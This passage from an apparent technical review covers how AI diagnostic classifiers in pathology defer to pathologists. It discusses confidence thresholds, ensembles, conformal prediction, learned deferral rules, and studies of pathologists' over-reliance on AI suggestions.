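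In both scenarios, the model answers for 80% of regions (its coverage) and is wrong on 2.5% of those (20 of 800, its retained error). Most studies of deferral report only these two figures, which are the same whether deferral prevents 30 errors or adds 10.

In the table, the model's answer is final unless it defers. With a region classifier, however, the pathologist decides on all 1,000 regions, so the laboratory needs to compare pathologists' errors on the 200 regions with and without the model's suggestions. Hiding these suggestions would protect pathologists who rely on them too much from 60 wrong ones, but it would also remove 140 correct ones.

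### Setting a confidence threshold

The simplest rule uses the model's own confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea back to work by Chow in 1970. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the model should answer only when:

(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of deferral

If an error is 20 times as bad as a deferral, the model should answer only when p, the probability that its answer is correct, is above 95%. Withholding a suggestion is much less of a burden than referring a case to a subspecialist, so a laboratory that does both should require a higher p to show a suggestion than to skip a referral.

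Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a missed cancer is as bad as 100 deferrals and a false alarm is as bad as five. The model should then return "benign" only if the probability of cancer is below 1%, return "cancer" only if it is above 80%, and otherwise defer to the pathologist.

This calculation requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. Neural networks can be accurate and still badly calibrated, as *TAP-Path* (2026) points out. Developers can correct this by rescaling the scores. They can also use the scores only to rank regions, and choose a cut-off that gives an acceptable error rate on regions with known diagnoses.

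The second approach needs a lot of data. Ruling out a 1% error rate takes 299 error-free results, all from regions that the model answers. If it answers only one region in five, the laboratory has to test about 1,500. The laboratory should also choose the cut-off on one set of regions and measure the error on another, because a cut-off that happens to suit one set will look better there than it really is.

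### Comparing several predictions

A single prediction gives little indication of how easily it could have been different. Monte Carlo dropout addresses this by running the same image through the network many times, switching off a random part of the network on each run. If the predictions vary widely, the software defers to a pathologist. An ensemble does the same with several separately trained networks, which is slower but produces more varied predictions.

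Newer ensembles combine foundation models, large networks that different groups trained on different collections of slides. In *When Foundation Models Disagree*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single model can be consistent and still overconfident, because every test of its uncertainty relies on the same flawed representation of the tissue. Another model may be uncertain about the same slide.

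The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H, which is zero when a prediction is certain and highest when it is split evenly between the options. For an ensemble it has two parts:

H(average prediction) = average H of the individual predictions + disagreement

Suppose five models each give a 60% probability of cancer. The average is 60%, and all of the uncertainty comes from the individual predictions. If three models give 100% and two give 0%, the average is again 60%, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models. If a log stores only the average, a reader can't tell whether every model's prediction was uncertain or the models gave confident predictions that conflicted.

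### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible diagnoses, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It can be added to any classifier:

1. The developer sets aside calibration regions, which have known diagnoses and play no part in training.
2. For each one, the software records how badly the true diagnosis fits the model's output. A common measure is one minus the probability that the model gave to that diagnosis.
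3. For a new region, the software tries each possible diagnosis in turn and calculates the share of calibration regions with that diagnosis that fit at least as badly.
4. It keeps every diagnosis for which this share is above the permitted error rate.

Suppose the permitted error rate is 5% and the model gives a new region a 4% probability of cancer. If 12 of 200 calibration cancers scored 4% or lower, the share is 6%, which is above the permitted 5%, so "cancer" stays in the set. If "benign" stays too, the set contains both and the software defers. If only six calibration cancers (3%) had scored that low, the software would drop "cancer" and answer "benign".

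For a permitted error rate α, the guarantee is:

P(true diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The formula holds if the calibration regions and the new ones are exchangeable, roughly meaning that they come from the same population and their order doesn't matter. It describes an average over many calibration sets and new regions, so a laboratory with a small or unlucky calibration set can fall short of that average. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives a similar warning about real deployments.

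The guarantee limits the error rate across all sets, but not among those that contain a single diagnosis. On 1,000 regions, a 95% guarantee allows about 50 sets that leave out the true diagnosis. If there are only two possible diagnoses and 800 sets contain both, those 800 can't be wrong. All 50 errors could then fall among the 200 single answers, making a quarter of them wrong. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, therefore advise against using conformal prediction to select the most accurate answers, although some published studies have done so.

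They also found that the average can hide weak results for dangerous diseases. On a collection of skin images with seven diagnoses, the sets included the true diagnosis more often than the target rate for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma. Developers can prevent this by calibrating each diagnosis separately, as in step 3, but this requires enough calibration regions for every diagnosis, including the rare ones.

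When there are only two possible diagnoses, a conformal set that contains both gives the pathologist no information except that the software has deferred. Conformal sets are likely to be more useful when there are many possible diagnoses, since narrowing 30 tumour types to two could help a pathologist choose the next stain.

### Results in pathology

The main pathology studies tested these methods on whole slides or whole biopsies, so their results may not hold for regions that a pathologist has chosen. In an early example, *Augmenting the Pathology Lab* (2019), Ianni, Soans and colleagues sorted skin slides into four broad classes. They set dropout-based cut-offs at one laboratory and tested them on 13,537 images from three others.

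In *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) also used dropout, in a model that separated the two most common types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. They fixed the uncertainty thresholds on the 941 training slides before testing on outside collections, whereas several earlier studies had chosen theirs after seeing how uncertainty was distributed in the validation data.

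In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) calibrated their method separately for benign and cancerous prostate biopsies and set the confidence level at 99.9%. They tested it on 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data, and on 179 with unusual tissue that pathologists also find difficult.

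| Study | Test | Coverage | Error with no deferral | Retained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ianni and colleagues | Skin, three outside laboratories, strictest cut-off | 20% | 22% | 2% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Lung cancer type, outside collection | 66% to 100% | 14.7% | 2.5% |
| Olsson and colleagues | Prostate, familiar laboratory and scanners | 78% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Olsson and colleagues | Prostate, unusual tissue | 20% | 25% | 8% |

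The lung coverage is a range across models trained on different numbers of slides, while the error rates are for the model trained on all the slides. Deferral raised that model's accuracy from 94.1% to 100% on a second outside collection, from the Mayo Clinic.

In all four tests, the answers that remained after deferral were much more accurate. The prostate error rates in the table are higher than the published ones because they count only the biopsies that the software answered. Olsson and colleagues report 0.1% and 2%, which are shares of all the biopsies, including the deferred ones. On the unusual tissue, for example, the software answered only 36 biopsies and got three wrong. It deferred 106 of the 108 benign look-alikes of cancer and misdiagnosed the other two as cancer.

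On the familiar biopsies, deferral cut the software's errors from 14 to 1 and sent 175 biopsies to a pathologist. If pathologists got 13 or more of those 175 wrong (7%), deferral would not have reduced the total number of errors. Olsson and colleagues didn't test this, and assumed expert accuracy on the deferred biopsies when they estimated the combined performance of software and pathologist.

Their calibration set was also too small for the confidence level they chose. It contained 366 cancers, and a new cancer from the same population has a 1 in 367 chance (0.27%) of fitting worse than all of them. The software would then rule out cancer under the method they describe, so it can't guarantee the 0.1% error rate that a 99.9% setting implies. The observed miss rate of one cancer in 354 (0.28%) is very close to the calculated 0.27%.

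Conformal prediction helped much less with grading. At 80% confidence, the software gave a single correct grade for 37% of cancers, several possible grades for 43%, a set without the true grade for 18%, and no grade for 2%. This is a problem because the pathologists in Browning and colleagues' study changed grades more often than anything else after seeing an AI result. But the sets with several grades usually contained two, and a pathologist may find it useful to know that the choice is between, for example, Grade Groups 2 and 3.

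In *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026), Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues combined five foundation models, each with its own small classifier. They trained each classifier to predict the slide's label and to match the other classifiers' probabilities, a method called deep mutual learning. The software averages the five predictions and defers slides with high predictive entropy. They tested it on prostate cancer grading and on finding breast cancer spread in lymph nodes.

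The researchers tried deferral rates from 5% to 50% on validation slides, chose the cut-off with the highest F1, and applied it unchanged to the test slides. On the prostate slides, their method gave a higher F1 after deferral than any other uncertainty method they tried. On one lymph node collection, the cut-offs carried over to the test slides only for the two versions of their method. But the search did not penalize deferral, so it could result in deferring half of the slides for a small gain in F1.

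Tchokponhoue and colleagues plot the retained error as a curve, which falls steadily as more prostate slides are deferred. They also report how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones, with a Cliff's delta of 0.65. This means that a randomly chosen misclassified slide would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen correctly classified one about 83% of the time. As a rough illustration, suppose that a quarter of the slides are misclassified and that the entropy scores follow a bell curve in each group. Deferring the most uncertain fifth of slides would then catch about half of the errors and reduce the retained error from 25% to about 15%, which is still far too high to leave the remaining slides unread.

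Mutual learning trains the classifiers to agree, although the method relies on disagreement as one of its warning signs. The researchers prove that their training objective limits disagreement, but five models can agree and all be wrong. They acknowledge that too much alignment may damage the uncertainty estimate. When they trained on one lymph node collection and tested on another, the version with less alignment was best at separating errors from correct predictions.

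Shen and colleagues kept their five models independent. Their method, CALIFUSE, checks whether the models give a slide the same label and whether their predictions for different parts of the slide are consistent. On all seven classification tasks, its confidence scores separated correct answers from errors better than those of the best single model or a simple average. Its probabilities were the best calibrated on six tasks, but the simple average was better calibrated on kidney cancer. A laboratory could use such scores to decide which slides need attention first, but it would need to check whether answers scored at 95% are right about 95% of the time. When all five models agree, CALIFUSE uses the probabilities of the most confident one, so a mistake that all five share could come with very high confidence.

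Tchokponhoue and colleagues needed 345 seconds per slide to run five models, compared with 153 seconds for one. The extra time should be much shorter for a single region, so running time is not a strong argument against using an ensemble in a region classifier.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold only considers whether the model is likely to be wrong. Learning to defer also estimates whether the person receiving the case is likely to be right. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeferredSeg*, give the general form, which for a single expert comes to:

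expected error = P(model answers and is wrong) + P(model defers and the expert is wrong)

This is the total from the 1,000-region example, expressed as a probability. Training a rule to minimise it requires the model's output, the true diagnosis and an expert's reading for each case. The rule can then leave a region to the model, even when the model is unsure, if pathologists usually do worse on such regions. With several experts, the formula has a term for each, and the rule also determines which expert should receive the case.

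The best-known tests of deferral in diagnosis come from radiology. Google's CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) system works with an existing AI model without changing it. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) explain how it learns from past cases. For each value of the model's score, CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinicians were right, then defers to the clinicians in the range of scores where they did better. It smooths these estimates because small datasets leave many cut-offs that look equally good.

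The researchers simulated CoDoC's use on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. Two radiologists had originally assessed each woman, with a third opinion where necessary. CoDoC, which deferred some cases to this process, matched the radiologists' cancer detection rate and reduced the number of women recalled for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000. Human reads fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case because CoDoC would replace the radiologists entirely on the cases it did not defer.

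The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It reduced false positives for three of them. For the other two, the researchers let the deferral rule learn from the test answers, which should have made its performance unrealistically good, but they still found almost no room for improvement. Those two systems were so much better than the radiologists that there was little to gain from using the score to decide when to consult them. A laboratory can fit a deferral rule to its own test answers in the same way to check whether deferral is worth pursuing.

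Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, added a third option. Their rule could accept the AI's answer, send the X-ray to a radiologist, or send it to a radiologist along with the AI's output. They tested it on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
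| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI | 92.3% |
| Best learned rule without the guidance option | 92.0% |
| Best learned rule with the guidance option | 97.5% |

The best rule deferred 38.2% of cases. It may not have learned to recognise difficult images, because a version that received only the name of the finding, such as an enlarged heart, and not the X-ray also scored 97.5%. That version must have learned which findings to leave to the AI and which to give to radiologists. A pathology laboratory could try an equally simple rule before buying a complicated system. It might show the model's suggestions for invasive cancer but withhold them for atypia, if its own records supported that choice.

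The guidance option also suits region classifiers, where a pathologist is always present and the choice is whether to show the suggestion. But the result comes from one small set of X-rays, and the researchers chose the best of many versions. They repeated the experiment on two larger collections and got similar results, though the guidance was simulated.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar tissue

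Deferral fails most dangerously when the model is confident and wrong, which can happen when the disease isn't among the diagnoses it can give. Dolezal and colleagues gave their lung model 4,015 tumours from other organs that were neither adenocarcinoma nor squamous cell carcinoma. The model should have deferred on all of them, but it gave 862 (21%) a confident label.

Pathologists can keep tissue away from the model only if they first recognise that its diagnosis isn't on the model's list. To find the model's errors on tissue they miss, a laboratory can search its log for confident answers on regions whose signed diagnosis isn't on the list. The overall deferral rate doesn't help find these errors, because one unusual tumour a week would barely change it.

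The search won't find wrong answers that the pathologist accepted. To find these errors, the laboratory needs a second pathologist to read a random sample of about 300 regions that the model answered, without seeing the model's suggestions.

The log should also keep each answer the software withheld, with its score and the cut-off at the time. Without these records, nobody can calculate how many errors deferral prevented or how many correct suggestions it withheld.

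### New scanners and new patients

A cut-off chosen on one laboratory's slides may not give the same accuracy elsewhere. Ianni and colleagues set three cut-offs that gave fixed levels of accuracy at the original laboratory, then applied them at the other three:

| Accuracy at the original laboratory | Accuracy at the other three | Coverage at the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 83% |
| 95% | 94% | 46% |
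| 98% | 98% | 20% |

The strictest cut-off still worked as intended, but only by deferring four in five specimens to a pathologist. With the loosest cut-off, the error rate was 17% instead of 10%, even though the researchers had adjusted the final network with about 520 slides from each new laboratory.

Olsson and colleagues isolated the effect of the scanner by scanning the same 449 prostate slides on two machines. When they trained the model on images from one and tested it on images from the other, the conformal error rate exceeded the permitted rate at every setting.

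The guarantee can also fail when the patients change. Mehrtens and colleagues trained their model on lymph node tissue from three hospitals, and its prediction sets missed their target coverage at two others. The sets also missed it when the researchers changed the proportion of tumour in images from the original hospitals. Calibrating each diagnosis separately protects against a change in how common a disease is, but not in how it looks. Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee.

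A lapse can be hard to notice because the output may look more decisive than before. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes this in kidney disease models that used patient data instead of images. In a new population, the prediction sets included the true answer for only 22% to 25% of patients, against a target of 90%. Yet two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

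The laboratory can catch this by counting how often the signed diagnosis falls outside the prediction set. At a permitted error rate of 5%, it should expect about five such cases in 100. If the guarantee still held, there would be about a 3% chance of seeing ten or more. The pathologist should record the diagnosis before seeing the set, because the set may otherwise influence the diagnosis used to check it.

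To detect the effects of a scanner change, the laboratory should plot scores and deferral rates separately for each machine. It should investigate a fall in the deferral rate as well as a rise, because a new scanner can make the model more confident without making it more accurate. Olsson and colleagues needed only 49 biopsies to detect a change of scanner with a statistical test, and 10 to 12 when the laboratory changed too. Those were large differences, and a gradual drift would take longer to detect. A laboratory that ran such a test every week at the usual 5% level would have two or three false alarms a year.

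### Simulated experts and real queues

The quality of a learned deferral rule depends on the quality of its information about the experts. Sun and colleagues describe simulated readers as the current standard in this field. Researchers create these readers by randomly changing some of the correct answers to imitate human mistakes, which can make an expert's errors much less predictable than they really are. For their main test, Sun and colleagues used real readings but had to pool several radiologists into one composite reader. Tian and colleagues, who apply deferral to parts of a medical image, used both synthetic experts and existing annotations by clinicians.

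A rule trained on a simulated expert who is right 95% of the time would send that expert every region on which the model is less reliable than that. If real pathologists got 35% of those regions wrong, the laboratory would have the 70 errors from the 1,000-region example. The records would show a gap between the error rate the developer assumed and pathologists' actual error rate on deferred regions. To measure that gap, the laboratory has to give a sample of deferred regions to an independent panel. Before that, it should ask the developer who the experts were and whether they read tissue under normal working conditions.

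Deferral also creates work. Suppose a laboratory submits 400 regions a week and the model defers 20% of them, or 80, to a subspecialist who can read 50. The queue grows by 30 a week, and after ten weeks it holds 300 regions, or six weeks' work. If a case includes five regions and any deferred region sends the whole case to the subspecialist, deferring 20% of regions could mean referring up to 67% of cases (1 − 0.8⁵).

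Tian and colleagues add a penalty during training to stop their rule from sending too many cases to one expert. This spreads the work more evenly but doesn't create more subspecialists. Olsson and colleagues warn that the number of deferrals could become unmanageable.

Signs of an overloaded service in the records include a growing delay between deferral and the expert's opinion, and referred cases that the original pathologist signs out without waiting for that opinion. If the diagnosis in such a case is wrong, it can raise difficult questions of liability. Another sign is that someone loosens the cut-off whenever the queue gets long. The deferral rate then falls only because the software shows suggestions it used to withhold.

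The laboratory can avoid much of this by deciding separately which suggestions to withhold and which regions to refer. In the example, the software could withhold its suggestion for all 80 regions but refer only the 50 where a mistake would do the most harm. The original pathologist would read the other 30 without a suggestion and could still ask a colleague or order another stain.

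## Showing the suggestion to the pathologist

If the software gives an answer, the laboratory has to decide when the pathologist sees it and in what form. Seeing the suggestion can help the pathologist correct a mistake, but a wrong suggestion can also lead them to give up a correct diagnosis.

### Before or after the pathologist decides

A pathologist can see the model's output either after recording a diagnosis (a second read) or while examining the tissue (a concurrent read). Several recent trials used a concurrent read. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), for example, eight pathologists saw each slide with a probability score and a heat map.

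The main advantage of a concurrent read is speed. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists classify 658 lung cases with and without their model, PulmoFoundation. Having the model's output on screen cut the median time per case from 95 to 76 seconds. A second read can't save time this way because the pathologist has already reached a diagnosis when the output appears.

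In a second read, the pathologist decides before seeing the model's suggestion, so the laboratory has an opinion that the model hasn't influenced and a record of what changed afterwards. Browning and colleagues used this approach in the first phase of their hospital study. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), a paper on face matching, cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide before seeing it.

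The drawback is that people may stick to their first answer even when it's wrong. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right in 1,384 decisions. The doctors switched to the right answer in only 139 of these (10%). They were much better at resisting bad advice, keeping their answer in 487 of the 569 decisions (86%) where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

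Pathologists behaved somewhat similarly in Leiby, Yao and colleagues' *iSight* (2026), where eight of them scored 200 immunohistochemistry images before seeing a model's scores. On one of the two image collections, the model judged the strength of the stain correctly in 70% of images and the pathologists in 57%. Yet when pathologists disagreed with the model, they adopted its answer only 21% to 34% of the time.

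A second read is still the better default for a region classifier. The pathologist has already examined the tissue in the box, so recording a diagnosis takes a few seconds, and a concurrent read would save little time.

### What to put on the screen

| Display | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | Quick to read and easy to compare with the pathologist's diagnosis | Looks the same whether the model was sure or nearly undecided |
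| Ranked list | Keeps other diagnoses in view and can suggest the next stain | The first entry may get most of the attention |
| Probability | Shows how doubtful the answer is | Misleads if it is badly calibrated, and readers can ignore it |
| Heat map | Can reveal that the model relied on ink or a fold | A bright area looks like evidence even when it isn't |

A ranked list is most useful when there are many possible diagnoses. For most of the slides it misdiagnosed, PathChat+ listed the correct diagnosis as an alternative, which a single label would have hidden. If the only options are benign and cancer, a list adds nothing to a probability. The screen should also make clear that the probability applies to the selected region, not the patient.

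A heat map is less useful with a region classifier than with a whole-slide tool, because the pathologist already knows where to look. Attention maps can also highlight the wrong tissue. In *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that on several tasks a model did better with evenly spaced tiles than with the tiles that received the most attention. An overlay that marks each cell the model counted is easier to check, because the pathologist can see whether the marked cells are tumour cells.

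None of these pathology trials compared one display with another, so the table rests more on reasoning than on experiment.

### An experiment with 28 experts

A suggestion can distort judgement in several ways. Automation bias is accepting wrong machine advice, or missing something because the machine didn't flag it. Anchoring is staying too close to a figure or diagnosis already seen. Confirmation bias is giving more weight to information that supports an existing belief.

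In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied the first two with image patches similar to the regions a pathologist might select. The participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician member of pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells, which laboratories need for genetic testing, in 20 patches of breast or bowel cancer.

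The participants first estimated the patches alone. Two weeks later they estimated the same patches again with a model's estimate on the screen. They could also see examples of the cells the model had detected and switch on coloured dots that marked all of them. In each round, half the patches had a 10-second countdown and blurred after 7.5 seconds. The estimates came from a real model, which was very accurate on about half the patches and often far from correct on the rest.

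| Average error, in percentage points | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant. But everyone did the AI round second, so practice may account for some of it.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 readings with AI, the participant's estimate moved across this threshold to the model's side. Only 29 of these changes corrected a mistake, even though the average error fell. The other 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, which gives the 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560) that Rosbach and colleagues report.

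The 7% is a share of all readings with AI, including those where the model was right or the participant had been wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among readings where the participant was right at first and the model was wrong. But some estimates near 25% would have crossed the threshold on a second reading anyway, and no group read the patches twice without AI to show how many.

Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common. They occurred in 19 of 280 readings with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. With only 19 readings in each group, this difference has a standard error of about 6 points and could be due to chance.

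### How strongly advice pulls

A more sensitive measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from the first estimate towards the advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 30%, the model suggests 60% and the pathologist settles on 45%, the weight is 15/30, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the pathologist adopted it completely. The weight is negative if the pathologist moves away from the advice, and undefined if the advice equals the first estimate.

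For most of their analysis, Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This also gives 0.5 in the example, but it ignores the direction of the change. If the pathologist had moved down to 15%, the reliance would be 0.25, but the weight of advice would be −0.5.

Average reliance was 0.51 overall, 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The difference was statistically significant, and is better evidence of an effect of time pressure than the number of reversals, which was 19 in each group. More experienced participants relied on the model less. Other things being equal, those with over 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five. Participants who had been more confident in their first estimates also relied on the model slightly less, while those who felt more confident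 with the AI present relied on it more.

A weight of about a half can be reasonable, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. The danger is giving weight to bad advice. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's own first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away, so participants could partly tell good advice from bad. This is more encouraging than the result of a small study cited in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, in which pathologists trusted AI regardless of its accuracy.

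But even a weight of 0.30 can change a decision. If a pathologist correctly estimates 30% and the model suggests 10%, the final estimate becomes 24%, just below the threshold for sequencing. With a region classifier, there is often no intermediate answer between the pathologist's and the model's, so a pathologist who defers to a wrong "benign" usually changes the whole diagnosis.

### When the pathologist and the model are both wrong

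A model can also do harm by agreeing with a mistake. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) call this false confirmation in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. Their study had the same design, and its 28 participants had the same mix of ages and jobs, so the two papers almost certainly analyse the same experiment.

They selected readings in which both the first and the final estimate were off by more than five percentage points. In 78 of these, the model's estimate was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the first estimate. In another 139, it was more than 15 points away.

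| | Model close to the first estimate | Model far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the model's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Confidence in the final answer, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

When the model made the same mistake as the participants, they gave it more weight and were more confident in the result. The countdown weakened the link between agreement and reliance, perhaps because people in a hurry relied on the model whether or not its output matched their judgment.

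The size of this effect is uncertain. When two estimates are close together, it's hard to tell statistically which one influenced the final answer. The researchers also kept readings in the first group only if the final answer was wrong in the same direction, a condition they didn't apply to the second. The simpler reliance score differed much less, at 0.55 and 0.49. Participants may also have felt more confident about the first group of patches before seeing any advice. A study cited by Rosbach and colleagues offers some support for the effect. In it, doctors judged the risk of recurring ear infections, and almost none revised a wrong decision that the AI had confirmed. Those cases made up two thirds of all the errors.

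Pathologists who choose the region themselves may be especially open to false confirmation. A pathologist who suspects cancer will tend to box the tissue that looks most like cancer, so the model receives none of the surrounding tissue that might have counted against the diagnosis. When the model returns "cancer", the pathologist may treat this as a second opinion on the slide, although their own suspicion determined the model's input.

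Suppose the pathologist and the model are each wrong on 10% of regions and can answer only "benign" or "cancer". If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of regions and both are right on 81%, so when they agree, their shared answer is wrong one time in 82. If the model instead repeats half of the pathologist's mistakes, both are wrong on 5% and right on 85%, so their shared answer is wrong one time in 18.

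Advice may also affect what a pathologist looks at next. *Do as AI say*, an experiment in which physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, suggests that a proposed diagnosis may direct attention to features that fit it. This evidence makes the risk plausible, but the researchers chose the patches that Rosbach's participants received. To test the risk, an experiment would need to compare pathologists reading regions they chose themselves with pathologists reading regions a colleague chose.

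### Cancers found alone and missed with AI

The clearest examples of over-reliance in diagnosis come from biopsies of the larynx. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight French pathologists, two of them newly qualified, read 115 slides twice, once with a whole-slide model and once without. The two readings were in random order, at least two weeks apart. Each slide was normal or showed low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal growth that may become cancer) or invasive carcinoma.

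With AI, the screen showed a diagnosis, a confidence percentage, a "high" or "low" confidence label and an optional heat map. The pathologists' sensitivity for carcinoma rose from 82.7% without AI to 88.8% with it. Each condition included 312 readings of the 39 carcinomas, and the number of readings that missed the carcinoma fell from about 54 to about 35.

In 19 of those 35 misses, the model also missed the cancer. All 19 came from six slides, most with crushed tissue or awkwardly angled cuts. In five of the 19 readings, the pathologist had found the cancer when working alone.

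Five readings are few, and some may reflect the ordinary inconsistency of reading a difficult slide twice, but the pattern is worrying. The screen showed that the model's confidence was low on all six slides. Two less experienced readers, one newly qualified and one not specialised in this area, still accepted the model's suggestion of "normal" or "low-grade dysplasia". One specialist accepted a wrong suggestion of "high-grade dysplasia", a less dangerous error because it is closer to cancer. Another specialist rejected "low-grade" and chose "high-grade", which was also wrong but closer to the correct diagnosis.

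The test slides came from the same hospital as the training slides, so the model may make more mistakes at other hospitals. The pathologists also didn't have the clinical information that might have made them doubt a benign result.

### Four readers and 120 lung cases

Cai and colleagues ran a similar test of LitePath, a whole-slide model designed for cheap hardware. Two junior and two senior pathologists classified 120 lung cancers, half of which had started in the lung and half had spread there from another organ. Each pathologist saw every case twice, four weeks apart, once with the model's prediction and once without it. One junior and one senior pathologist began with the prediction, and the other two began without it.

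| Reader | Correct alone | Correct with AI | Errors corrected | New errors | Less time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior 1 | 94 | 110 | 25 | 9 | 11% |
| Junior 2 | 92 | 111 | 27 | 8 | 14% |
| Senior 1 | 111 | 117 | 8 | 2 | 12% |
| Senior 2 | 113 | 118 | 7 | 2 | 11% |

Every reader was faster and more accurate with the suggestion. Together they corrected 67 errors and made 21 new ones. The juniors got wrong 9% of the answers they had got right alone, compared with 2% for the seniors.

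Of the 24 errors that remained with AI, 21 were on cases that the same reader had classified correctly without it. Cai and colleagues call these 21 errors "AI-induced", but they counted every change from right to wrong, whatever the model had predicted. Wrong advice could have misled the reader, but the reader could also have rejected a correct prediction or judged the case differently the second time.

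Four readers are too few to give a reliable rate for juniors or seniors in general. The task was also much simpler than routine diagnosis, with two possible answers, equally common, and no benign cases.

### When a net gain hides new errors

Accuracy rose in all of these trials, which is a good reason to use such tools. Rejecting the larynx model because of the five lost cancers would have left more cancers undiagnosed overall. But these tools help some patients and harm others, and average accuracy doesn't show how serious the new errors are. A tool that corrects 20 grades but causes two missed cancers produces 18 more correct reports overall, yet it may do more harm than good.

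The balance also depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose that pathologists are right on 85% of regions, that correct advice fixes half of their errors, and that wrong advice overturns 30% of their correct answers. If the model's errors are independent of theirs, then out of 1,000 regions:

| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected | New errors | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71 | 13 | +58 |
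| 80% | 60 | 51 | +9 |
| 75% | 56 | 64 | −8 |

At 80% accuracy, the tool produces a small net gain despite 51 new errors. If a new scanner reduces the model's accuracy to 75%, the tool becomes harmful even though pathologists use it the same way as before.

The model in the PulmoFoundation trial could rarely have misled pathologists, because it was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and Guo and colleagues counted 12 readings (0.2%) in which a pathologist gave up a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one.

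That percentage is low mainly because it includes all the readings where the model was right. In the 120 readings where the model was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's in 93. The pathologist had already been wrong without AI in 81 of those 93, and had switched from a correct diagnosis in the other 12. Since at most 39 of the 120 diagnoses were correct without AI (120 minus 81), the pathologists gave up at least 31% of those correct diagnoses (12 of 39).

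But the same trial suggests that pathologists can trust a good model too little. With AI, they were wrong in about 440 readings, while the model was wrong in only 120. They therefore made a wrong diagnosis in more than 300 readings where the model's suggestion was correct.

Planting errors in the AI's suggestions gives researchers enough mistakes to study. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

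Any measured rate of over-reliance also depends on the reference standard. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), an X-ray study, over-reliance was 15.6% on all 50 images using the original labels, and 7.8% on the 27 images that were unambiguous under an independent standard. A laboratory that measures over-reliance on the model in cases of atypia, where experts often disagree, could easily count reasonable agreement with the model as a mistake.

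### Countermeasures

| Countermeasure | Evidence in pathology |
|---|---|
| Recording a first opinion | Leiby and colleagues and Browning and colleagues used it, but neither tested whether it reduces over-reliance compared with a concurrent read |
| Showing the model's confidence | Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues included it in their display, and less experienced readers disregarded low confidence |
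| A pop-up warning when confidence is low | Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose it but didn't test it |
| Seeded errors | Researchers have used them to measure over-reliance, not to reduce it |
| Training | No comparison of trained and untrained readers in these trials |

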